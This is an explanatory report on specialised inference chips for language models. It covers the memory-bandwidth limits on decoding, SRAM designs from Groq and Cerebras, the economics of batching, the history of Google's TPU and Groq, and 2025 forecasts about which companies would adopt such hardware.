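# Specialised inference hardware for language models, and whether many companies will adopt it

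## What running a language model demands of a chip

Running a trained language model is called inference, and specialised inference hardware is chips and systems designed mainly for that task, especially for producing answers quickly. Training is the earlier computation that creates the model, and it takes weeks on thousands of chips. Most companies do both on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of which are sold by Nvidia. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A few other firms, including Groq and Cerebras, have built chips that do little or no training and produce text several times faster than a GPU usually does.

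Whether this hardware spreads from a few providers to many companies depends on what counts as adopting it. A company can design its own chip, as Google and Amazon do, and pay for engineers, licences and factory set-up before the first chip works. It can buy finished hardware and install it in its own data centre or in leased space. Or it can rent what the hardware produces, paying a cloud service by the token or by the hour. The number of companies taking each route can change independently. If a thousand software firms send their requests to one provider that bought its machines from Cerebras, a thousand firms rent, one buys and one designs. The cost of each route depends on the work a chip has to do for every word of an answer.

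### From prompt to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. The model itself is a long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Meta's Llama 3 70B, which engineers often use as a test case, has 70 billion weights. They fill 70 GB of memory at one byte per weight and 140 GB at two bytes, the format in which many developers publish their models.

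Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It applies each weight it reads from memory to every token of the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic per read, and the speed of that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. In decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. It has to read the weights again for every token, and for a single user it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second, therefore limits the speed of decode.

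To generate each token, the chip must read the model's weights and also refer back to the text so far, through an operation called attention. Recomputing the earlier text every time would be wasteful, so the chip stores intermediate results for each past token in a key-value (KV) cache and reads them back at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that one user's cache for Llama 3 70B takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens of text and 43 GB at 128,000. Two users can share that memory only if their text is the same.

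Many recent models use mixture of experts, a design that lowers the number of bytes per token. These models divide a large part of their weights into groups, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion, its active weights, for any one token. The hardware must still store all 671 billion, because the next token may need different experts.

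Two kinds of memory matter here. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, mounted right beside the processor. It holds a lot of data and is fairly fast, and GPUs and most other AI chips rely on it. SRAM sits on the processor chip itself, where it takes up area that could otherwise hold arithmetic units. It is much faster than HBM but holds much less data. GPUs also have some SRAM, such as the roughly 50 MB of shared cache on Nvidia's H100, but far too little to hold a language model.

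### The ceiling on speed for one user

These facts give a simple upper limit on decode speed:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A 70-billion-weight model takes up 70 GB at one byte per weight. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100, the GPU used for much of the AI boom after 2022, lists 80 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s. Reading all the weights for each token takes about 21 milliseconds at that rate, so one user can receive at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token is 140 billion operations, which the H100 can do in roughly 0.07 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar result for an older GPU at two bytes per weight, with 70 milliseconds of reading and half a millisecond of arithmetic.

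*Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) reports simulations of an accelerator at clock speeds from 200 to 1,400 MHz. Once memory became the bottleneck in decode, raising the clock speed shortened decode time little or not at all.

The maximum speed falls as the chip has to read more bytes for each token. A user with 128,000 tokens of text adds 43 GB of cache to each step, which lowers the maximum from 48 tokens a second to about 30, and the model and cache no longer fit on one H100. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 GB of active weights at one byte each, would reach about 90. Newer GPUs raise the maximum by reading memory faster. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 TB/s, enough for 114 tokens a second on the 70 GB model. Its successor, Rubin, reads about 20 TB/s, enough for roughly 285.

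A provider can also use more chips, and how it divides the model among them greatly affects speed. It may put the first layers on one chip, the next layers on another, and so on. The chips then work in turn, so each token still waits for all 70 GB to be read from memory at the speed of a single chip, and the provider gains memory capacity but no speed. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, makes this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. If the provider instead splits every layer across all the chips, they read their shares at the same time and their bandwidths add up, but they must exchange partial results several times in every layer before any of them can continue.

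That waiting grows with the number of chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, adds the two terms together:

time per token = communication time + bytes read ÷ (number of chips × bandwidth)

As a provider adds chips, reading time falls and communication time rises, so speed peaks at some number of chips, even if cost doesn't matter. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight, Erdil puts the peak at 234 tokens a second, on 26 H100s. At that point communication takes about 2.6 of the 4.2 milliseconds per token, more than reading does. By the formula, eight times the memory bandwidth would only a little more than double the best speed. Even so, 234 tokens a second is far above the old standard for a fast enough model. When the research group Epoch AI published Erdil's work, it recalled that this standard was the pace of human reading, about ten tokens a second.

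Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), of Nvidia's research arm, are much more optimistic in *Efficient LLM Inference*. Their model of the same process gives Llama 3 70B about 2,100 tokens a second on 128 chips with HBM. Their estimate is higher mainly because they assume faster exchanges between chips. They also assume one byte per weight and slightly faster memory, but those differences are minor. Erdil started from the delays in Nvidia's own communication software, about a microsecond for each hop between GPUs, with many hops per exchange. Davies and colleagues allowed 1.5 microseconds for a complete exchange, a figure they took from fast special-purpose links.

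Measured speeds can fall far below the limit set by memory bandwidth, at least on GPUs with ordinary software. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) considers a server of eight B200s running GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 21 GB of active weights at half a byte each. The bandwidth formula allows 3,047 tokens a second for one user, but the best result conventional serving software reached in the paper's benchmark was 256. The paper attributes the gap more to delay than to bandwidth. A GPU runs a model as thousands of small programs, and starting and synchronising each one takes time, which matters a great deal once a token takes less than a millisecond.

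### What faster memory costs

SRAM almost entirely removes the memory ceiling. The Groq 3 chip, which Nvidia sells under licence from Groq, has 500 MB of SRAM that the processor reads at 150 TB/s. The Cerebras WSE-3, a chip the size of a dinner plate, has 44 GB that it reads at 21,000 TB/s, according to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026). The table applies the formula to the 70 GB model, assuming the chips work in turn.

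| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for one user | Chips needed to hold 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (HBM) | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 48 tokens/s | 1 |
| Groq 3 (SRAM) | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | about 2,100 tokens/s | 140 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (SRAM) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 300,000 tokens/s | 2 |

No system comes near 300,000 tokens a second, because other limits apply well before that. Davies and colleagues count three data exchanges per layer. A Llama model of this size has 80 layers, so at 1.5 microseconds each the exchanges take 0.36 milliseconds per token. That alone would limit one user to under about 2,800 tokens a second, even if memory were infinitely fast. Designers of SRAM-based chips have therefore put as much effort into communication as into memory. Cerebras keeps most of the traffic on one piece of silicon. On Groq's chips, a compiler schedules every movement of data in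 advance, so that no chip has to wait for data that arrives at an unpredictable time.

The time spent on arithmetic also matters again. On an H100, about 300 users would have to share each reading of the weights before the arithmetic took as long as the reading, compared with four on a Groq 3 chip, according to Nvidia's figures.

The last column shows the drawback. One H100 holds the model with 10 GB to spare. Holding it on Groq's chips takes 140 of them, which leaves no room for anyone's KV cache. A single user with 128,000 tokens of text would need 86 more. The count is also high in practice. Patel and Singh report that serving a 70-billion-weight Llama model took about 576 chips of Groq's earlier generation, in some nine racks, to give each user about 300 tokens a second.

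Several groups of chip designers have concluded that this price is too high for general use. *SPAD*, a 2025 proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, leaves SRAM out of its decode chip because of the cost of holding the model and the caches. Davies and colleagues found that at very high speeds on a small model with short texts, a wafer-sized SRAM design gave one user 1.6 times the speed of HBM, and at least ten times the output per watt at such speeds. At ordinary speeds the SRAM designs were nearly ten times less economical, and with 128,000 tokens of text they could not serve the model at all. Nvidia earns its living from chips with HBM, so a reader might discount that result. The record of the SRAM companies supports it, though. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that both Groq and Cerebras later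 had to add external DRAM when language models outgrew their chips. (Ma and Patterson work at Google, which also builds its chips around HBM.)

Ma and Patterson estimate that a gigabyte of HBM became 35% more expensive between 2023 and 2025, as manufacturers stacked more layers, while the price of ordinary DRAM fell by about half between 2022 and 2025. All kinds of memory then became more expensive in 2026.

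### Many users at once

Serving users one at a time would be too expensive for almost any provider, so providers process many requests together in a batch. To produce the next token for every user, the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch rather than once per user. Two measures describe the system's performance. Speed per user, which the industry calls interactivity, is the number of tokens one person receives per second. Throughput is the number the system produces per second for all users together, and it largely determines the cost of a token.

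Suppose the H100 in this example rents for $2 an hour, the rate that Erdil assumes, and serves one user with 4,000 tokens of text. It produces 47 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost about $12. Its memory has just enough room for seven such users. With all seven, each user gets 42 tokens a second, about a tenth fewer, because the chip has seven caches to read. Together they get almost 300 tokens a second, which brings the cost of a million tokens below $2, about a sixth of the cost with one user.

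More memory lets the provider add more users to a batch, but each added user saves less. Pope explains that each step takes at least as long as reading all the weights, even for a single user. The cost per token also has a minimum, because each user needs their own arithmetic and cache. Pope says a provider that does not batch can have costs a thousand times higher than one that does. Once the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, adding users slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token.

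Mixture of experts raises the economical batch size. The chip reads only the active weights for a single user, but nearly all the weights for a large batch, because different users' tokens go to different experts. Erdil gives the expected share of experts read as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where b is the number of users in the batch and each token uses one expert in s. If each token uses one in eight, the chip reads 12.5% of the expert weights for one user, 66% for eight users, and almost 99% for 32. The provider then has to spread that reading across many more users. For a DeepSeek model on a rack of GPUs, Pope estimates the economical scale at about 2,000 simultaneous users and 128,000 tokens a second, perhaps a thousandth of the worldwide traffic that Google had announced for its Gemini models.

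Few companies have 2,000 people waiting for a token from the same model at every moment. A company with less traffic can buy its own machines and leave some of their capacity unused, or rent from a provider that combines its requests with those of other customers.

The trade-off between speed per user and total output is steeper at some speeds than at others. In the model of Davies and colleagues, Llama 3 70B with short texts on 128 chips gives a lone user 2,059 tokens a second. Slowing that to 1,913 multiplies the output per watt nearly thirtyfold, because around thirty users can share each reading of the weights while adding almost nothing to the time. The effect is weaker with longer texts, because the users' caches then hold more data than the shared weights. On real GPUs, Shan and colleagues found that raising speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput per GPU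 from roughly 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A provider that sells the fast setting has to make up for that thirtyfold loss by charging more, and some customers do pay several times the normal price for speed.

### Degrees of specialisation

Chip designers give up different amounts of flexibility for speed or economy, and the GPU keeps the most. It can train models and handle both phases of inference, so its owner can move it from one job to another. Stratechery gives the example of Anthropic, which in 2026 rented a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, many of them previously used for training, to serve its own customers. The drawback of this flexibility is that a GPU leaves much of its expensive memory bandwidth unused in prefill and most of its arithmetic capacity unused in decode.

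An inference-oriented accelerator with HBM keeps the general layout but shifts the balance towards serving. Patel and Singh see Google's Ironwood, a 2025 chip with 192 GB of HBM at 7.37 TB/s, as a turn in this direction, although it can also train models. *SPAD* goes further and proposes separate chips for prefill and decode. Its decode chip has much smaller arithmetic units than a GPU, since large ones would mostly wait for memory. Dividing inference between different kinds of chip in this way is called separated inference, or disaggregation in the industry. Qualcomm's AI200 instead gives up memory speed for capacity, with 768 GB of cheaper, slower memory on each card, on the bet that capacity matters more.

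SRAM-based decode chips, such as those from Groq and Cerebras, specialise in fast output. Their memory is so small that they work best alongside other chips, and Nvidia now pairs Groq's chips with GPUs that handle the prompt and the KV cache. When ordering, buyers must decide how much fast capacity to install, and Shan and colleagues stress the risk in this. GPU operators who misjudge the demand for speed can correct the mistake in software, whereas owners of dedicated chips are left with idle machines or have to turn customers away.

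The most specialised chips are designed for a single architecture or a single model. The start-up Etched builds a chip only for Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A designer can go further and fix one model's weights in the circuits, so the chip doesn't have to read them from memory, the step that limits decode on a GPU. The buyer of such a chip cannot load a better model when one appears.

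## 2013 to 2024: inference chips before and after language models

### Google's first Tensor Processing Unit

Google built its first inference chip because of a forecast about voice search. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), the company's engineers had discussed special processors for its data centres since 2006, but for years saw no reason to install them, because the few programs that would have gained could run almost for free on spare capacity. In 2013 they projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, and neural networks did the speech recognition, Google would have to double its data centres, which would have been very expensive with ordinary processors. Google therefore started an urgent project to build a chip for inference only, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of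 a GPU, and kept buying GPUs for training. It designed, built and installed the chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months.

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each output is a sum of many inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The TPU does this in a grid of 256 by 256 units. In every clock cycle, each unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running sum. With 65,536 units working 700 million times a second, the chip peaks at 92 trillion operations a second, counting multiplication and addition separately. The weights enter the grid from the top and stay in place while the inputs move through from the left, so the chip multiplies each input it reads from on-chip memory (SRAM) by 256 weights. This saves energy because reading a large SRAM takes much more power than the arithmetic.

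The designers also saved energy and space by using 8-bit integers and a simpler design. 8-bit integers are usually precise enough for inference, and multiplying them takes a sixth of the energy and circuit area needed for 16-bit floating-point numbers. The chip has no caches, branch prediction or other features that general-purpose processors use to speed up the average case, and its control circuits take up just 2% of its area.

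Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, both of which Google used at the time. They tested six of Google's own programs, which represented 95% of its inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Its performance per watt was 30 to 80 times as high, excluding the power used by the host server. With the server included, it was 17 to 34 times that of the CPU and 14 to 16 times that of the GPU. Google did not publish what it pays for chips, so the comparison uses power as a stand-in for cost.

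The GPU performed poorly partly because of a limit on response time. The developers of one program required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the GPU could process only 16 requests at a time instead of 64, which cut its throughput to 37% of its maximum. The TPU processed 200 at a time and reached 80% of its maximum throughput.

The TPU also had a memory problem. It kept weights in a separate 8 GB of ordinary DRAM, which it read at 34 GB/s, and it had to perform about 1,350 multiply-and-add operations with each byte of weights to keep its grid busy. One of Google's most heavily used programs, running in batches of 200, needed only 200 operations per byte, so it ran at 12 trillion operations a second, about an eighth of the chip's peak. Jouppi and colleagues simulated possible improvements and found that four times the memory bandwidth would make the chip three times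 as fast on average, while four times the clock speed would do almost nothing for programs limited by memory. They thought that with more than 15 months, Google could have fitted the faster memory that the K80 already had.

Those programs had between 5 million and 100 million weights. Llama 3 70B has 700 times as many as the largest. Nine first-generation TPUs would have barely enough memory to hold it at one byte per weight, and working one after another, they would take two seconds to read the weights for each token. Google's later TPUs use HBM and can also train models.

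### The bet on on-chip memory

Jonathan Ross, one of the engineers on the TPU paper, left Google and started Groq in 2016, according to Fortune (2024). Cerebras was founded at about the same time. Both companies tried to remove the memory bottleneck by keeping a whole network in SRAM on the processor, so that it didn't have to wait for external memory. Ma and Patterson call this plausible for its time. Networks were small then. ResNet-50, an image classifier that chip designers used as a standard test, has 25 million weights. According to *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), they take up about 100 MB at four bytes each. At one byte each they take up 25 MB.

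Groq's first chip had room for that several times over. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a 25 by 29 millimetre chip with about 230 MB of SRAM, which it can read at roughly 55 TB/s. A newsletter article, *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU*, gives 80 TB/s for the same chip. Even the lower figure is about 1,600 times the speed at which the first TPU read its weights.

Groq's chip has no cache hierarchy. In a conventional processor, caches hold copies of recently used data, and circuits decide as a program runs which copies to keep and which of several competing requests goes first. The time a read takes therefore varies, and software cannot predict it exactly. Groq removed these circuits and moved their decisions to the compiler, the program that translates a neural network into instructions before the network runs. The compiler assigns every number a place in memory and every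 instruction a clock cycle in which to start.

To make that possible, Groq arranged the chip in vertical strips, each with one function. Some strips store data, some multiply matrices, and others do simpler arithmetic or rearrange data. Data moves horizontally across the strips, and each strip reads the data it uses as it goes past. The compiler uses the number of cycles each instruction takes, and the number data takes to travel between strips, to calculate exactly when each operand will arrive. When an instruction must wait, the compiler inserts another that does nothing for a set number of cycles. The chip has 144 separate instruction queues, which synchronise only once, at the start of a program, and stay in step afterwards.

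Abts and colleagues tested the chip on ResNet-50. It classified 20,400 images a second, by the company's count four times as many as other modern GPUs and accelerators. It processed one image at a time, taking less than 49 microseconds for each. Other chips need large batches to be efficient, so this was an advantage for any service that has to answer each request immediately. The test didn't cover networks too large for the chip.

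Cerebras pursued the same idea with far more memory. Chipmakers normally print many copies of a design on a silicon disc called a wafer and then cut it up, because their equipment cannot print a single pattern larger than 858 square millimetres. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and runs wires across the lines where others would cut. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested Cerebras's second-generation chip, which has 40 GB of SRAM, as much as about 170 Groq chips, and reads it at 20,000 TB/s. Until 2024 Cerebras officially sold its machines only for training.

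### Why one model needed 576 chips

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 350 GB, 3,500 times as much memory as ResNet-50's weights do at four bytes each. Storing GPT-3's weights would have required more than 1,500 Groq chips or nine Cerebras wafers.

Groq's engineers responded by joining chips together, partly because of models the size of GPT-3. Abts, Kimmell and colleagues (2022), in *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning*, describe 72-chip racks, each made up of nine servers with eight chips. The compiler schedules the traffic between chips as well as the work inside them, so data never has to queue for a busy link. Scheduling across chips is harder than within one because each chip has its own clock and the clocks drift apart. The chips therefore exchange counter values every 256 cycles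 and correct the difference. A group of 264 chips can reach one another's memory in at most three hops, but their combined memory is only 56 GiB (about 60 GB), less than a 70-billion-weight model needs at one byte per weight.

In November 2023 Groq (2023) announced that it was running Llama 2 70B, Meta's model of that size, at more than 300 tokens a second per user. The system had 576 chips. A Groq engineer said that the weights took one byte each and most intermediate results two, according to *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU*. The memory then adds up as follows:

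total SRAM = 576 × 230 MB ≈ 132 GB

weights = 70 GB, or the whole memory of about 304 chips

remainder = 62 GB

Groq shortened the weights because at two bytes each they would have taken 140 GB, more than all 576 chips could hold. The shortened weights left 62 GB for everything else, including the program's instructions, intermediate results, data moving between chips, and the users' KV caches. A cache for 4,000 tokens takes 1.3 GB, so 47 users would have filled that space even if nothing else had needed it. Eight Nvidia H100s, which fit in one server, have 640 GB of memory, enough for the same weights and the caches of more than 430 such users.

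Accounts of the installation's size differ slightly. The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips* explains that one of the nine servers in a Groq rack is normally a spare, but that Groq used all nine for its benchmark. With all nine in use, 576 chips fill eight racks instead of the nine needed when the spares are idle.

Memory did not set the speed. At 300 tokens a second, each token took 3.3 milliseconds, and reading 70 GB from SRAM would have taken at most 1.3 milliseconds of that, even if the chips had worked strictly in turn. Much of the rest was presumably spent passing results between hundreds of chips. Groq's public service was somewhat slower than the demonstration system. Groq (2024) reported that in February 2024 Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured 241 tokens a second on the same model.

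The Next Platform expected a successor, due in 2025, to do the same work with about 100 chips in two racks. Groq designed that chip but never shipped it. According to *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026), the links between chips could not reach their advertised speed.

### From selling machines to selling tokens

Groq had a fast chip but almost no customers before language models. Ross told The Next Platform in 2023 that buyers had found their existing hardware fast and cheap enough, and that Groq had "zero interest" until it demonstrated a language model about two months before the interview. Language models were the first workload that many buyers could not run fast enough. By the time of the interview, Ross said, customers had reserved Groq's first 40 racks, enough for five systems of 576 chips.

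Few companies could buy such a system. *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* estimates that running a 70-billion-weight Llama model stored at two bytes per weight would take 650 of Groq's cards and cost about $13 million. A buyer would have to spend all of that before serving the first user, because the model can't run until all its weights fit in SRAM. A provider that owns the machines and sells their output can spread the same cost over thousands of customers.

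Groq took that route in early 2024. It opened its cloud service to any developer in March, according to Sacra's *Groq Moves From Hardware to Cloud*. By April, according to Weights & Biases' *Groq Pivots to the Cloud*, the company had moved away from selling hardware, which is hard for a start-up, and Ross described the cloud business as the plan all along. Analytics India Magazine reported that, four weeks after the launch, Ross counted 70,000 developers and said Groq would still install hardware on the premises of a customer who needed millions of tokens a second.

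Two competing start-ups with their own AI chips followed. Cerebras opened an inference service in late August 2024, and SambaNova opened one about two weeks later. The Next Platform's *The Battle Begins For AI Inference Compute In The Datacenter* (2024) collected their figures for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Service | Tokens per second for one user | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Groq (as reported by Cerebras) | 250 | $0.64 |
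| Cerebras | 450 | $0.60 |
| SambaNova | about 500 (expected) | $0.70 |

Most of these numbers came from the companies, and the figures for Groq came from a competitor. Cerebras pointed out that it kept the weights at two bytes each and that Groq had cut them to one, which can lower the quality of the answers. At two bytes per weight the model takes 140 GB, so Cerebras needed four of its wafers to hold it. Cerebras said its service was 20 times as fast as the usual GPU cloud services. The Next Platform put it at about five times the speed of the best single eight-GPU server, and thought it unfair that Cerebras had left out larger GPU systems.

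SambaNova ran its models on 16 chips. It reached 1,100 tokens a second on the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion weights, and Artificial Analysis measured 132 tokens a second on the largest, which has 405 billion. SambaNova charged $0.12 per million tokens for the small model and $6 for the large one, which is 50 times the price for about 50 times as many weights.

These prices were low for such fast output. A customer who received 450 tokens a second from Cerebras around the clock would have paid about $23 a day for 39 million tokens, generated on four shared wafers. The service could cover its costs only if many customers used the same wafers at once.

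The Next Platform thought the services were loss leaders, meant to attract companies that would later buy machines to keep their data and models in-house. That proved wrong for Groq, at least. Two years later it was a cloud company with 13 data centres and more than five million developers, according to Converge Digest's *Targets 200 MW Capacity by 2027* (2026). Those developers were renting, and their number shows little about how much they use or pay. In 2024 Ross had predicted to VentureBeat that most start-ups would be using Groq's chips by the end of that year. Revenue is a rougher but harder measure of adoption, and Patel and Singh's 2026 survey cites an estimate that GPUs still bring in roughly 80% of all revenue from AI accelerators.

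### The dispute over Groq's costs

Groq had claimed in 2023 that its system was ten times as fast as Nvidia's at a tenth of the cost. The Next Platform doubted the cost claim. A server with eight H100s cost about $400,000, so to match a tenth of that price, Groq's 576 chips would have had to cost $69 each, including the servers and networking. The journalists suspected that Groq was comparing energy instead, since it put its own use at 1 to 3 joules per token and Nvidia's at 10 to 30. The speed comparison also favoured Groq. Ross said that a typical Nvidia system managed 10 to 30 tokens a second, which is what GPUs deliver when their operators set them up to serve many users cheaply. By Erdil's estimate, 26 H100s can run a model of this size at 234 tokens a second when speed matters more than cost.

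SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published the more detailed criticism in February 2024, when Groq's demonstrations of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, were drawing wide attention. In *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, Patel and Nishball (2024) accepted that Groq was much faster than anyone else for a single user. They argued that buyers should judge hardware by performance per dollar of total cost, including power, servers and capital, and that performance has to include how many users a system can serve at once.

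Groq did well on the cost of silicon alone. Patel and Nishball estimated that one of its wafers, made with an older process, cost less than $6,000, compared with about $16,000 for one of Nvidia's. A wafer has room for roughly 72 chips of Groq's size, so the silicon for 576 chips would cost less than $50,000 if every chip worked. Groq also avoided paying for HBM, which cost Nvidia about $1,150 per H100, and for the expensive packaging that joins memory to processor. Patel and Nishball found that Groq produced more tokens per dollar of components than GPUs set up for maximum speed, even when the GPUs used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step.

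The comparison reversed when Patel and Nishball looked at GPUs set up for throughput, as most providers use them. Nvidia's hardware then delivered about ten times as many tokens per dollar of components. One H100 could hold Mixtral, and two had enough memory for large batches, whereas Groq used 576 chips. Groq was about to introduce batches of three users, while providers running the uncompressed model on GPUs needed batches of 64 or more to make a profit. Groq's system also included 144 CPUs and 144 TB of ordinary memory, which added to its cost. A server of eight GPUs has two CPUs. Yet Groq charged $0.27 per million tokens, matching competitors that Patel and Nishball believed were already losing money or barely breaking even. They asked whether Groq, which was raising funds at the time, was subsidising the price to attract attention.

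An engineer writing on 01.me (2024), who had built SRAM-only systems at Microsoft Research Asia eight years earlier, reached a similar view from the memory figures. The engineer thought the approach suited the neural networks of that time but not language models, whose KV caches leave too little room for large batches. The figures for Llama 2 70B support this view. Eight GPUs have room for nine times as many users' caches as 576 Groq chips, so they can share each read of the weights among many more users.

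Ross's answer was about the company's finances as a whole. In August 2024, when Groq raised $640 million, he told Fortune that the company did not intend to live off investors and would get "every dollar back" on the hardware it deployed. He said that OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, did not care how much money he lost. Ross's claim is consistent with the estimate that Groq's tokens cost more to make than those from GPUs in large batches, because Groq could still recover its investment if customers paid enough extra for speed, or if its cheap silicon kept its spending low.

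The case for these chips depended on customers paying extra for speed, and in early 2024 there was little sign that they would. Patel and Nishball reported that providers saw no market for fast output at ten times the normal price. They expected that to change once AI agents, which carry out many steps in a row, became popular, and by 2026 some customers were paying several times the normal price. SemiAnalysis then became more favourable towards these chips, though it did not withdraw its calculation. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, describe SemiAnalysis as a long-time "SRAM machine hater" that changed its mind when Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Fortune (2025) read that deal as a sign that the economics of AI chips were still unsettled. In March 2026 Patel, Xie and Nishball repeated the 2024 verdict that a system of Groq chips on its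 own is uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, but added that its speed can earn a large premium.

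## 2025: the prediction that many companies would adopt specialised inference hardware

### Who predicted what

Several people predicted in 2025 that specialised inference hardware would spread, but they had different adopters in mind. SambaNova, a chip start-up that had opened an inference service the previous September, came closest to predicting adoption by many companies. In *AI 2025 Predictions* (2025), published on 7 January, it wrote that "companies will seek specialized AI accelerators", which SambaNova sells, to depend less on Nvidia. It expected businesses to shift enough spending by late 2025 for Nvidia to lose 5% of its market share and up to $10 billion of revenue, while the whole market grew by about 200%. Nvidia could lose that share and still grow very fast. For example, a company whose share falls from 80% to 75% while its market triples sells 2.8 times as much as before.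 TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, reported that Nvidia's results reached a record high in early 2026.

Jonathan Ross, whose company Groq also sold inference hardware, argued in a September podcast interview, 20VC's *Groq Founder, Jonathan Ross* (2025), that two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, would have to build their own chips. This prediction was partly against Groq's interest, since an AI company with its own chips needs fewer of Groq's. But it was consistent with his argument in February, in 20VC's *Jonathan Ross, Founder & CEO @ Groq* (2025), that Nvidia loses in inference.

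*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027 that appeared in April 2025. Dean expected the leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027 and to make more chips for their own use. As early signs, Dean cited OpenAI's hiring of engineers who had designed Google's TPUs and its plan to design a first chip in 2025. Most of the leading company's chips would still come from Nvidia. The new inference chips would raise the performance per unit of silicon area of the average AI chip made in 2027 only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100.

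The inference chip imagined in Dean's forecast has as much silicon as 60 H100s and costs $600,000. It has 100 times the H100's arithmetic capacity and 200 times its memory bandwidth, which suits decode, but it still keeps its weights in HBM. Dean assumed a model with 10 trillion weights, which take up 5 TB at half a byte each. One chip has 17.8 TB of memory, enough for the weights and the caches of 440 users. A Cerebras wafer, which Dean priced at $2 million to $3 million, holds 44 GB, so a buyer would need 114 wafers for the weights alone, at a cost of at least $228 million.

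Dean did not predict wide adoption and expected computing power to become more concentrated. At the end of 2024, by Dean's estimate, American users outside the big AI developers had 23% of the world's AI computing power, and users elsewhere outside China had 18%. Dean expected each group's share to fall to 11% by the end of 2027. The scenario's timetable may also have been too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, found that its quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. If chip design progressed at the same pace, chips due in early 2027 would arrive around the end of that year.

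Financial analysts mostly expected large cloud companies to be the adopters. Barclays projected that Nvidia would be able to serve only about half of the growing market for inference chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Fights to Stay One Step Ahead of AI's Many Evolutions*. A few companies with in-house chips could take the other half. *The Golden Age of Customized AI Chips*, from the asset manager Neuberger Berman, gives Amazon's Trainium 2 as an example, with savings of 30% to 40% compared with Nvidia's GPUs. Zheng (2025), in *As AI Computing Demand Shifts to Inference, a Door Opens*, reported that people in the industry expected domestic chips to gain in China, because data centres there had bought Nvidia's mainly for training.

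### The shift in spending

Almost all of these forecasts were based on a shift in spending from training to inference. Fortune's explanation at the end of 2025 was that training is a sunk cost, and a model earns money only when someone uses it. Deloitte, the consultancy, estimated that inference accounted for a third of all AI computing in 2023 and half in 2025, and would account for two-thirds in 2026. Neuberger Berman reported that Barclays expected more than 70% by 2026.

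Deloitte's figures come partly from *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), a World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of SambaNova, which sells inference hardware. Liang wrote that training had outweighed inference by about two to one in 2023, and mentioned "an emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025. He gave no data for either figure and no number for 2026, writing only that inference would dominate by a growing margin. There is little doubt that inference's share is growing, though. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference could take more than 40% of all data-centre power demand in 2030, including demand from ordinary computing. That would be about 88 gigawatts, more than all data centres used in 2025.

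Demand for inference can grow without more specialised hardware, because GPUs do inference too. Deloitte expected sales of inference-optimised chips to rise from over $20 billion in 2025 to at least $50 billion in 2026, but it expected general AI chips, worth $200 billion or more, to do most of the computing. Its list of companies with inference-optimised chips includes Google, Amazon and Meta, which design chips for themselves, and Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, which sell to others. Deloitte also expected companies to spend more than $50 billion on AI machines for their own premises in 2026. It thought they would buy the same GPU servers as the large data centres, at $300,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight GPUs. In Deloitte's view, many companies would buy AI hardware, but little of it would be specialised for inference.

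### Reasoning models and agents

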